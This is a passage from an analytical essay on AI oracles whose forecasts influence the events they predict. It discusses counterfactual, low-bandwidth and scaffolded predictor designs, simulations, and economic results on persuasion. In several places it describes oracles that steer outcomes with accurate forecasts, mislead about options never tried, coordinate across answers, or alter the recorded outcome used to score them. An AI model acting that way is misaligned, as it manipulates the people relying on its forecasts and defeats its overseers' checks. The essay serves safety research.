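In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described a less exotic version, in which the machine only has to treat some predictor, perhaps a rival system, as nearly always right. Suppose the machine forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising whatever looks implausible. If an important official in the story consults the rival and the rival turns out wrong, that looks implausible, so the machine changes the rival's forecast. The official would then act differently, so the machine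 has to change the rest of the story too. It stops revising when the rival's forecast and the official's response agree. Maxwell later conceded in the comments that this isn't certain to happen, because a revision that fixes one part of the story can spoil another. The problem still undermines the proposal in the situation where it matters most, because a world with one widely trusted oracle will probably have several.

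### Accurate forecasts of a coin toss

Unintended self-fulfilment might seem fairly benign if it at least left people with accurate forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) measures accuracy by *calibration*, which means that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number. It shows that a learner can always get arbitrarily close to calibration, however people react to the forecasts and even if their reactions change abruptly at some forecast values. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, about as fast as when forecasts have no influence.

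Good calibration can be worth very little. In Perdomo's example, announcing any probability up to 50% makes the event one percentage point more likely than announced, and announcing anything higher makes it one point less likely. As on the road with the sudden cutoff, no single forecast is consistent, but alternating at random between 50% and a hair above it is almost perfectly calibrated. It passes every test that doesn't distinguish between two nearly identical forecasts. But the event happens about half the time, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is 0.25. Always announcing 0%, or always announcing 100%, would have cut that error to 0.01.

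Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should sometimes steer events as well as match them. This remedy is awkward for anyone worried about oracles that steer. The predictor with an error of 0.01 achieves it by making the event nearly certain or nearly impossible. The error is the same either way, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. If the event is a war, only making it nearly impossible would be an improvement on a 50% chance.

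The example also requires forecasts to influence outcomes very strongly, with a slope of 1 everywhere except at the break, so we can conclude little from it about forecasts that barely move outcomes. But it does show that we can't use an error-free forecasting record as evidence that an equilibrium is good.

### Leaving the choice to written rules

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to keep the machine from choosing between forecasts when several may come true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate the part that predicts from the part that decides what to announce. This is the current design for the Scientist AI programme.

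The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and its target is the probability that a careful Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing that data. Nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This also rules out indirect ways of doing so, such as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. If the developers later observe the effects of an announcement, they may add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary facts about what the system said and what happened next. Kosoy's learner went wrong partly because it ignored what it had said.

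Unlike Maxwell's dualist, this predictor is supposed to account for its own influence. Its designers treat each announcement as an intervention, so they can have it estimate the chance of a run *if the system announced 10%*, then 20%, and so on. Together, the answers give the reaction curve. Each answer has a definite value, and the predictor never has to pick a consistent forecast.

A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, picks the forecast. It looks for announcements that would still be right once made. If it finds several, it must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and the designers allow preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm as one criterion. If it finds none, it can announce the number that comes closest to being right. A guardrail then compares announcing the forecast with saying nothing, and withholds it if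 the announcement would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. If the bank would have a 10% chance of a run with no announcement, announcing 90% multiplies the odds of a run by 81. The guardrail would presumably block that announcement, but the scaffold would already have chosen 10% instead.

For the bank this seems right, and better than letting the starting point determine the forecast. The founder's case is harder, because somebody has to decide whether her failure counts as a harm, and her investors and competitors may disagree. People still have to make that decision under this design, but they can debate it openly.

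Bengio and colleagues also want to rule out a predictor that steers through many small, accurate forecasts. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number toward a target value by announcing 75% whenever the number is below the target and 25% whenever it is above. The number would move half a unit per step toward the target on average, so it would cover 100 units in about 200 steps, and every forecast would be accurate.

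The paper's remedy is a symmetry condition called *consequence-invariance*. If two futures are mirror images under the starting assumptions, the predictor must treat them alike. Any pull towards +100 on one side then requires an equal pull towards −100 on the other, so the predictor can't converge on +100 from every starting point. It could still converge on zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Most futures people care about, such as a bank surviving or failing, aren't obviously mirror images of each other.

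According to the paper's main safety theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, but they can't calculate either directly. Their argument also excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause, and one false forecast about one bank might be such a case. Protection against those harms comes instead from the predictor's accuracy and the scaffold's rules.

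Whether influence stays small also depends on two assumptions. The guardrail treats silence as the cautious option, which is wrong if people need the warning. It also checks announcements one at a time. The paper acknowledges that many acceptable announcements could add up to an unacceptable effect, so developers must separately check or assume that they don't. So far the design is a list of requirements with supporting arguments, and nobody has shown a working system that meets them.

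### Announcing a range

Heitzig would not let the scaffold choose either. Announcing any single number would favour one of the founder's possible futures, so the oracle would announce a set of probabilities, using a mathematical rule fixed in advance to determine the set.

An obvious rule would be to announce a set that contains the chance that results from announcing it. That is too weak. The set containing only 10% qualifies and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose, while the useless answer "between 0% and 100%" always qualifies. Heitzig asks for more. Readers may narrow the answer down to any part of it and act on that part, so the result of every such reading should lie inside the set, and the set should contain nothing else. In symbols, the set C must satisfy

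C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is now the chance of success after people act on the set C′. The empty set counts as a part of every set, and Heitzig reads it as a refusal to answer, so the baseline always belongs to C.

Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. Adding values to C can only add possible readings, and so can only add results. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest solution whenever a rule has this property, and the oracle announces that solution. The oracle can build this set by starting with the baseline, adding the result of announcing the baseline, then adding the results of announcing any combination of those, and continuing in the same way.

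If the answer has to be an unbroken interval, the smallest one is often easy to describe. It runs from the baseline to the consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there, provided that higher forecasts never make the event less likely, the curve has no breaks, and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those that its individual values would cause. In the drug trial, the baseline is already consistent, so the answer is just 30%. For the company whose profit would be 6 without a forecast, it is 6 to 10.5. The interval's width is the gap between the outcome without a forecast and the outcome the forecasts would lead to, so readers can learn something about the oracle's influence that they couldn't learn from a single accurate number.

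Heitzig's detailed version of the founder's case sets her baseline at 40%, not the 25% in the opening table. Announcing 40% gives her a 31% chance, announcing 31% gives about 23%, and the corrections continue down to 10%. The interval is therefore 10% to 40%. Without the requirement of an unbroken interval, the set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points above that. Neither version includes 80% or 90%, because corrections starting at 40% never reach them. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" rule that includes every consistent forecast, which gives 10% to 90%.

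To work out how these answers affect her, Heitzig assumes she reacts to the middle of the range, and that a wider range pulls her chance back towards 40%. Under these assumptions, her prospects are as follows.

| What the oracle announces | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 40% (smallest interval) | 22% |
| 10% to 90% (even-handed) | 41% |

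The smallest interval contains its own result, as promised, and the oracle didn't choose it. But it also cuts the founder's chance almost in half. Heitzig acknowledges this, since the aim is to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence. The designers still have to choose between the smallest answer and the even-handed one, and that choice changes the founder's chance by 19 points. Heitzig considers this a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better.

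The answer can also depend heavily on a baseline that nobody can observe once the oracle gives its forecast. If the founder's baseline were 79%, the interval would run from 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would run from 81% to 90%. Heitzig argues that this jump is appropriate because the founder's prospects do divide at 80%, but an oracle with an ordinary error of two points in its baseline could give her either answer. The interval result doesn't cover the busy road, where a higher forecast makes a jam less likely.

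Heitzig suggests using the rule to break ties in the scaffold designed by Bengio and colleagues, but cautions that their scaffold announces one output and this rule produces a set. The combination would need good estimates of how people would react to announcements the oracle never makes. Most of those estimates would go unchecked, because we can only observe what happens after the announcement it does make. Bengio and colleagues propose staging small artificial cases in which forecasts affect results and adding them to the training data. It is unknown whether lessons from these cases would carry over to a bank run, and Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem.

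## Is it enough to restrict what the oracle may say?

Skeptics who accept that an oracle might choose its words for their effect propose limiting it to fewer possible answers. An oracle that writes long reports can choose among an enormous number of texts, and some will influence readers much more than others. Allowing it to answer only yes or no reduces its choices to two.

### Fewer answers to choose from

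A choice among m permitted answers carries at most log₂(m) bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no, about 3.5 bits for 11 answers, and 6.7 bits for a whole-number percentage. A short list might also limit the answers' side effects on the world. Suppose these effects follow a bell curve. An oracle that always picks the answer with the largest effect will on average get an effect 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two answers, 1.6 with 11 and 4.9 with a million. Cutting a million answers to two therefore shrinks that distance above the mean almost ninefold. But the size of a standard deviation depends on how strongly readers react, and shortening the list doesn't change that.

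A coarse list of permitted answers can sometimes keep a weakly influential oracle honest. Suppose the reaction curve has a slope of 0.2 and the consistent forecast is 70%. A score-maximising oracle that can name any number announces 76.7%. If it can use only multiples of ten, it announces 80%, which is even further from the consistent forecast. If the nearest alternatives to 70% are 50% and 90%, it announces 70%, because moving to 90% would lose more in accuracy than it gained in predictability. For the quadratic rule and a straight reaction curve, the restriction works only if the gap between permitted answers is more than twice the exaggeration the oracle would otherwise choose. When the consistent forecast falls between two permitted answers, rounding to such a coarse list can introduce an error as large as the one the list was meant to remove.

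The low-bandwidth oracle comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke. Its designers write a list of answers they believe are safe, including a blank one. The oracle picks an answer, people read it and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. For example, the oracle might be asked which of m listed companies' shares will do best over the coming week. If the company it names finishes in place r, the oracle receives (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. Because investors see the answer, naming a company can push up its shares and so increase the oracle's reward.

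Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions too. They prefer questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them, but they also allow questions that are *top answer preserving*. If R(a) is the reward for answer a, the condition is that the same answer maximises both

E[R(a) | the oracle says nothing] and E[R(a) | the oracle says a].

The answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent must still be the best one to announce.

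The drug trial meets this condition. Suppose readers treat "pass" as a 90% forecast and "fail" as a 10% forecast. If the oracle says nothing, "fail" is right 70% of the time and "pass" 30%. Once announced, "fail" is right 72% of the time and "pass" 36%, so "fail" is still best. The founder's question does not meet the condition. If the oracle says nothing, "fail" is right 75% of the time and the other answer 25%, but either answer is right 90% of the time once announced. More generally, if announcing an answer never changes its expected reward by more than δ, the best answer under silence stays best as long as it leads by more than 2δ. When influence is weak, announcing can therefore change which answer is best only if the answers were close under silence, as skeptics would expect.

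However, a question can meet this condition even when answering it makes a bad outcome more likely. Suppose a troubled bank has a 60% chance of a run if the oracle is silent, 95% if it answers "run" and 20% if it answers "no run". "Run" is the better answer under silence. It is also the better answer to announce, because it would be right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for "no run". The question passes the test, but the oracle's answer raises the risk of a run by 35 percentage points compared with silence.

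### Armstrong's simulation

In 2019 Armstrong compared several kinds of oracle in a simulation. On each turn the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, the world produces a number y, and the oracle's loss is (x − y)². The average outcome f(x) is

- 2x + 2 when x is at most −1,
- x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1,
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is above 1.

This curve has two consistent forecasts, −2 and 4. The outcome varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 0 for announcements up to −2.5, 1 for announcements between −2.5 and 1, and x for announcements above 1. Armstrong also included a rare answer near 2.5 that corrupts the measurement, so that the recorded loss is zero whatever happens.

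| Announcement | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | (corrupted) | (corrupted) | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The first oracle does not account for its own influence. It starts with a random number, then announces the average of all the outcomes so far. It settled at 4, where its loss is 16, in 69.3% of 1,000 runs, and at −5, where its loss is 9, in the other 30.7%. Where it settled depended mostly on where it started, since forecasts near −2 move away from it and 30% of the range lies below −2. The oracle's loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled.

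The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 turns trying them in rotation and the remaining 9,000 repeating the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%, and the expected loss was 1 in both cases. A third oracle follows the same procedure with 101 permitted answers, spaced 0.1 apart. It found 2.5 during the trial period and announced only that number afterwards.

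The fourth is a counterfactual oracle. On a random tenth of the turns, the simulation publishes 0 instead of the oracle's number, and the oracle learns only from those turns. Its forecast converged to 1, the average outcome after an announcement of 0. If people then read that forecast, the average outcome is 2.

The list of 11 answers excluded the corrupting answer partly by luck. A list of only five evenly spaced answers (−5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5) would have included it. Eleven answers drawn at random from the 101 would include it about 11% of the time. A shorter list is less likely to include a bad answer, but designers who can't recognise the bad answer can't be sure they have left it out.

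The short list also did little to limit the oracle's influence on the outcome. An announcement of 0 leads to an average outcome of 1. The low-bandwidth oracle moved that average to −2 or −4, while the counterfactual oracle moved it only to 2. In about half the runs, the low-bandwidth oracle settled on announcing −3, which was wrong every time because the outcome was then −4.

Armstrong drew the reaction curve by hand, chose where to put the corrupting answer and gave each oracle a very simple way of learning. The simulation proves that these designs can behave very differently on the same problem, but we can't infer from it how often real questions resemble that problem. The slope is 2 over much of the curve, far above the rough estimates from schools, so the results are no evidence against the claim that ordinary forecasts have little influence.

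### One bit can start a bank run

The main objection to short lists is that an answer's influence comes from how readers respond to it, and a short answer can provoke as strong a response as a long one. Suppose the newspaper's AI can say only "run" or "no run", and readers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. On the curve used earlier, the chance of a run is 94.6% after "run" and 8.1% after "no run", so the first answer is right 94.6% of the time and the second 91.9%. An oracle rewarded for being right will therefore say "run", which is in effect the forecast it would have given if it could announce any percentage.

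*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) explains that a sender with as many signals as the receiver has actions can directly recommend any action. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw has two actions, so two signals are enough to recommend either one.

For example, suppose 30% of banks are sound, and depositors stay only if they think their bank is at least 60% likely to be sound. Without any information, they leave every bank. A regulator could pass all the sound banks and two in seven of the unsound ones. Half of all banks would then pass, and their depositors would stay because 60% of those banks would be sound. A longer report couldn't keep depositors in more banks, because at least 60% of the banks they stay with must be sound, and only 30% of all banks are.

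Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a harder case, in which investors have private information and a bank survives only if enough of them keep their money in it. They assume investors respond in the plausible way that is worst for the regulator. Even so, the regulator's best public announcement leads all investors to act alike. If public news never changes which of two investors is more optimistic, no announcement, however detailed, works better for the regulator than a simple pass or fail.

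Their regulator wants to prevent a collapse and commits to a disclosure rule in advance, which an oracle might not do. Announcements also don't change the outcome for banks that are too weak to save or too strong to fail. But for banks in between, a one-bit announcement can determine what a whole market does.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers restricts it more when readers have many options. Aybas and Turkel (2019) prove in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that if a sender has k messages, adding one more can raise its payoff, measured from its worst outcome, by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message could therefore triple the payoff, but a twelfth could add no more than 20%. In one of their examples, eight messages give the sender everything it wants, while two give it only an eighth of that. A limit of two answers could be a real protection for readers choosing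 among eight treatments, but it would be of little use to readers deciding whether to withdraw money or evacuate a town.

Designers could restrict the content of the list as well as its length. If the newspaper's AI could announce only a 0%, 10% or 20% chance of a run, the actual chance would stay between 8.1% and 15.8%, but the AI couldn't warn anyone about a bank in serious trouble. Readers have a practical reason to ask an oracle only if its answer could change a decision. The best hope is therefore to find questions where the decision doesn't affect the event, such as whether it will rain when someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

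In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. The announcement, *Contest*, acknowledges that restricted oracles can't answer every question or discuss what a question means. It suggests using a low-bandwidth oracle to choose among a million research projects. The funder would support the oracle's pick and another team chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its team did better over the year. Because both teams get money, the funding alone can't make the oracle right. But if people know which team it picked, that team might attract better staff or more generous judges, so it would be safer to keep the pick secret. Choosing among a million projects also lets the oracle convey about 20 bits, three times as many as the 101-answer oracle in the simulation.

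*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) lists the joint winners for the low-bandwidth oracle as an idea for predicting crime and one for critiquing plans. King and Mertens also use crime prediction as an example of a forecast that can produce its own confirmation. Even if the oracle can give only a few answers, whether it is safe to ask it about crime depends on what the police do with the answer.

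### Safe answers can add up

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against combining answers. Suppose designers are confident that any of the 32 five-bit messages is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together the oracles can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and the designers have checked only the halves. If they can verify the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second, the oracles cannot coordinate. But many answers make no sense until both halves are in, so the first half can't be verified on its own.

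A single oracle can do something similar over time, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require its reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only its reward for the current answer. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a drifting number, the predictor could steer the number to a target using only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. Each forecast conveys one bit and is accurate, so neither a short list nor prompt verification would prevent the steering. An episodic reward would give the oracle no reason to steer toward a distant target, although its answers could still have a large combined effect by accident.

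### One forecast for each response

People can ask for a separate forecast under each response they might make, as Hudson's hospital did for its two treatments, instead of limiting the answers. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. No single forecast is correct, because any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any forecast of 50% or less leads to one.

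A pair of conditional forecasts can remain true even when people act on them. For example, the oracle can say that the chance of an outbreak is 100% without social distancing and 0% with it. If officials then impose distancing, there is no outbreak and both forecasts are still true. Climate scientists make forecasts of this kind when they predict global temperatures under several scenarios for future emissions.

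Restricting the oracle to conditional forecasts works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the responses it lists. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. Suppose the oracle forecasts that an outbreak is certain without official distancing, and this frightens people into staying at home. If officials then decide against distancing, the outbreak may not happen, which would make the forecast wrong. The oracle would also need to list the public's own caution among the responses. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

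Even when the condition holds, the forecasts affect which response people choose, and the hospital example showed that an oracle can gain by lying about the one they reject. The harm can be much larger than the oracle's gain. Suppose two options have success rates of 89% and 10%. Failure under the second is slightly more predictable than success under the first, so steering the decision-maker to the second raises the oracle's expected score from 0.902 to 0.910. The decision-maker's chance of success falls by 79 percentage points. When a weakly influential oracle gives a single forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy limits how much it exaggerates, but here the penalty never applies to the false forecast because the rejected option is never tried.

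A decision-maker could test every forecast by sometimes choosing at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues, 2014) shows that an oracle has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if each has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the oracle's score by the probability of the option they took. If that option had a one-in-ten chance, its score is multiplied by ten. An option's contribution to the oracle's expected score therefore doesn't depend on how often the decision-maker takes it, and the oracle gains nothing by steering them.

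To keep the oracle's predictions honest in the epidemic example, officials would occasionally have to let an outbreak happen. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to options that bad, and that taking them with very small probability requires a very large amount of training data. If officials took an option once in 10,000 decisions, developers would need about 10,000 decisions to observe it once.

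Competition between predictors could reduce this drawback. Hudson proves that with the zero-sum scores described earlier, the decision-maker can limit randomisation to options they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. Forecasts for those options will then be honest in equilibrium, and nobody has to try catastrophic options. The proof again assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities.

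Other forms of competition can make the problem worse. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites research showing that forecasters exaggerate in winner-take-all contests. In a *decision market*, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and an organisation uses the prices to choose one. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), using such markets for real decisions is generally hard, because a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision may still profit by steering the organisation to a worse option.

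People could also ask for a recommendation and reward the oracle according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues show that this can identify the best option for a broad class of preferences. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy. If results range from 0 to 1 and the best option beats every other by more than 0.2 on average, the oracle can't increase its expected reward by recommending a worse option, as long as the bonus is at most 0.2. In the example with success rates of 89% and 10%, the honest recommendation would score about 1.07 and the lie about 0.28. But developers would have to specify what counts as a good result, one of the problems they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

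## Is it enough to restrict who reads the answer?

A forecast that nobody reads can't change the event it predicts, but it is no use to anyone. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth one, is a compromise. People read nearly all of its answers, but it earns a reward only for the few they never read.

### Scoring the hidden answers

Suppose a city asks the oracle how likely a road is to jam tomorrow. After the oracle answers, the system makes a random draw. With a small probability, say 1%, it permanently hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits for tomorrow's traffic and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after the shutdown.

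If ε is the probability of hiding and p₀ is the baseline, the expected reward for announcing p under the quadratic rule is

ε × [1 − (p − p₀)² − p₀(1 − p₀)].

The unpredictability penalty, p₀(1 − p₀), is fixed because an unread answer can't affect the event, so a score-maximising oracle does best by announcing p₀. For the busy road, that is the baseline of 90%. A small ε shrinks the reward but doesn't change which answer is best. If people always read the answers, the formula would have f(p) in place of p₀, and the oracle could gain by making the event more predictable.

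The design doesn't need a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that predicts the next item in a series of observations. Its record contains a special symbol wherever the system hid a prediction, and people always ask what would come next if that symbol appeared.

This removes the incentive to steer, but the answer still has an effect when people read it. If the city publishes the 90% forecast, drivers avoid the road and the chance of a jam falls to 18%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecasts. Investors reacted as in the company example earlier. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published. Under their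 formula, the actual profit ends up 30% above the published forecast, a typical error of about 4.4.

Investors might notice this and mark the forecasts up by 30%. But then they would react to the higher number, and profits would be 48% above the published forecast. If they kept correcting for their own reactions, they would end up at the consistent forecast, 75% above the published one. So readers can bring back the fixed point by themselves. If there are several fixed points, as with the bank, the baseline determines which one repeated correction reaches, and that one may be bad even though the oracle didn't select it.

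### Is it the right question?

Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world its readers are not in. This seems right for a driver deciding when to leave, who wants to know what traffic will be like after everyone has seen the forecast. The 90% figure is badly wrong about that.

The objection matters much less when announcing the baseline doesn't change the outcome. The drug in the first example has a 30% chance of passing its trial whether or not anyone reads the forecast, so a forecast made for the case where no one reads it is still correct when people do. Sometimes people also want to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. A city deciding whether to publish traffic forecasts, for example, needs to know how bad the traffic would be without them. The unread forecast also has a single value, whereas there may be several consistent forecasts or none.

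People could ask for both forecasts. Armstrong suggests comparing the prediction the system makes assuming its answer stays hidden with the one it makes without that assumption, to see how manipulative the answer might be. For the road, the two forecasts are 90% and 50%, and that gap is a clear warning. But the comparison can miss influence completely, because it measures only the effect of the answer the oracle gave. If the bank's baseline is 10%, both forecasts can be 10%, even though a forecast of 90% would also come true.

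*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, proposes a related method that uses two copies of the system. People ask the first copy what would happen if its answer were immediately deleted. Before anyone reads the answer, the second copy judges whether showing it would cause harm, but doesn't alter it. The paper also notes that if the imagined deletion contradicts everything in the system's data, any probability could count as correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design avoids this problem because some answers really do stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design instead has the predictor estimate the effect of each possible announcement.

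### Two oracles, one question

Hiding an answer achieves little if people can get the same answer somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden. Let F be the quantity in question, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events in which the system hides the first and second answers. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected value of F when only its own answer is hidden. If people then read the second oracle's forecast, that value includes their reaction to it. But they want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value when both answers are hidden.

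*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other oracle's forecast. The only forecasts that are stable for both are fixed points.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two labs forecast jams on the busy road, each independently hides 1% of its answers, and drivers react to one visible forecast just as they would to two matching ones. When the first lab hides its answer, drivers still see the second lab's forecast 99% of the time. If both oracles announce p, then p must satisfy

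p = 0.99 f(p) + 0.01 × 90%.

For the road, f(p) is 90% − 0.8p. A single counterfactual oracle would announce 90%. If there are two, and each learns only from its own hidden answers, they would announce 50.2%, which is almost exactly the consistent forecast of 50%.

That makes the traffic forecast more accurate, but the bank example is more worrying. If the bank has a 10% chance of a run without any forecast, both oracles could settle at 10%. They could also both settle at about 88%, and a run would then be about 88% likely. Neither oracle has any incentive to cause a panic, and each correctly predicts what happens when its own answer is hidden. The oracles would probably stay near 10% if they started there, but a crisis could move them to the higher forecast, and hiding one answer at a time would do little to bring them back.

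The labs could fix this by sharing a random draw, so that they always hide their answers together. A commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that without such coordination, separate groups' oracles would learn from one another's forecasts. But competing companies would have to agree on which questions count as the same. Even a single lab could struggle with this, because its staff will want an answer to every important question and may ask again in different words after the system hides the first answer.

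Asking what would happen if the oracle didn't exist does not easily avoid self-fulfilling predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle. The first oracle would then have to predict the second one's forecast, and the reasoning could continue until it reached a fixed point. Asking about a world where nobody can build oracles would stop this, but that world might be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody knows how to train an oracle on it.

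The same essay suggests asking the oracle what would happen if a simpler oracle with fixed answers took its place. This question is well defined because the real oracle's answer doesn't affect the imagined outcome it is predicting. But if the stand-in always announced a 90% chance of a jam, the real oracle would announce 18%, and once drivers had read that, the chance of a jam would be about 76%.

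### What hiding costs

The oracle learns only from the answers people don't get to use. With 1% of answers hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 results. That may be fine for traffic forecasts, but an oracle that answers ten questions a year about possible banking crises would wait ten years on average for one hidden answer. Hiding more answers would speed up learning, but people would lose more of the forecasts they wanted.

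The expected harm from hiding an answer also rises with the stakes. If a flood warning would save 1,000 lives, a 1% chance of hiding it means ten more deaths on average. People may also have to act without the answer so that the oracle can be scored. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

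Hiding only the answers to minor questions, in the hope that the oracle will behave the same way on major ones, gives up one of the main advantages of the design. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if the learner can't predict which cases will be used for training, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. An oracle that behaves well in training should then behave well in use. If the system never hides answers about wars or bank failures, the oracle can distinguish those questions from the ones used for training.

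Random hiding also doesn't determine what the oracle is trying to do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* compares the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the question is about fiction but may still choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle could likewise forecast a world where nobody reads its answer while considering how that answer will affect the real world. Training discourages this, because an answer chosen for its effect on readers scores worse whenever it is hidden, but the discouragement is weak if the distortion is small.

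Another problem is that the scoring program is itself part of the world. The researcher Alex Turner raised this problem in a comment on the essay on random selection, whose author had claimed that self-confirming predictions "can't happen" with a secure scoring program. In the discussion that followed, the author considered an oracle that tries to change the recorded outcome to match its forecast. In training, it would look the same as an honest oracle until it found a way to change the record. The author later added a note to the essay saying they had changed their mind. This danger seems remote for an ordinary forecasting system with no access to the records, but less so for a very capable one.

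### One minister or a million depositors

Most institutions that worry about the effect of a forecast don't hide it from everyone. They show it to fewer people. Whether this helps depends on each reader's *leverage*, meaning how far the event's probability moves when that reader's belief moves by one unit. If everyone believes the forecast and their effects simply add up, the slope is the sum of the readers' leverages:

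α = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ.

Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. A finance minister who expects a failure arranges a loan to the bank, which makes failure less likely. Small depositors who expect a failure withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely.

| Who reads the forecast | Leverage of each reader | Total slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 finance minister | −0.5 | −0.5 |
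| 1,000,000 small depositors | +0.0000001 | +0.1 |

The minister's reaction to the forecast has five times the effect of all the depositors' reactions combined. If everyone reads the forecast, the slope is −0.4. Keeping it from the depositors, who are almost the entire audience, changes the slope to −0.5. The oracle's influence grows slightly because the depositors' reactions no longer offset part of the minister's.

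In this case the larger influence is probably welcome, since the minister is trying to save the bank. And because a higher forecast makes failure less likely, there can't be a second consistent forecast. But confidentiality doesn't make a score-maximising oracle honest. If the consistent forecast is a 30% chance of failure, the oracle does best by telling the minister 35%. The minister then responds more strongly and the chance falls to 27.5%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Scoring the oracle only on hidden answers would remove this incentive.

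Central banks show that a small audience can have a lot of influence. The US Federal Reserve keeps its staff's detailed economic forecasts confidential for about five years, but the committee that sets interest rates reads them straight away. If the staff forecast high inflation, the committee may raise rates and bring inflation down. Confidentiality prevents businesses and investors from reacting to the forecast directly, but the people with the most control over the result still see it. Investors can also react to the committee's decision and guess what the forecast was.

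Embargoes on official statistics, by contrast, limit the audience only until the release. Statistical agencies commonly publish figures such as inflation and unemployment at a fixed time so that nobody can trade on them early. This makes access fairer, but it gives no reason to expect a smaller total reaction once everyone has the number. Neither practice shows how much secrecy lowers the slope. Measuring that would require comparing secret forecasts with similar public ones.

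### Poll bans and leaks

Elections provide better evidence. According to *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (2023), a report by WAPOR and ESOMAR, two international associations of pollsters and market researchers, 46% of the 157 countries covered limit the publication of polls before an election. Another 15% don't allow election polling at all. Publication bans are longest in Latin America, where the median is seven days. In Europe, half the countries with a ban impose it for only two or three days.

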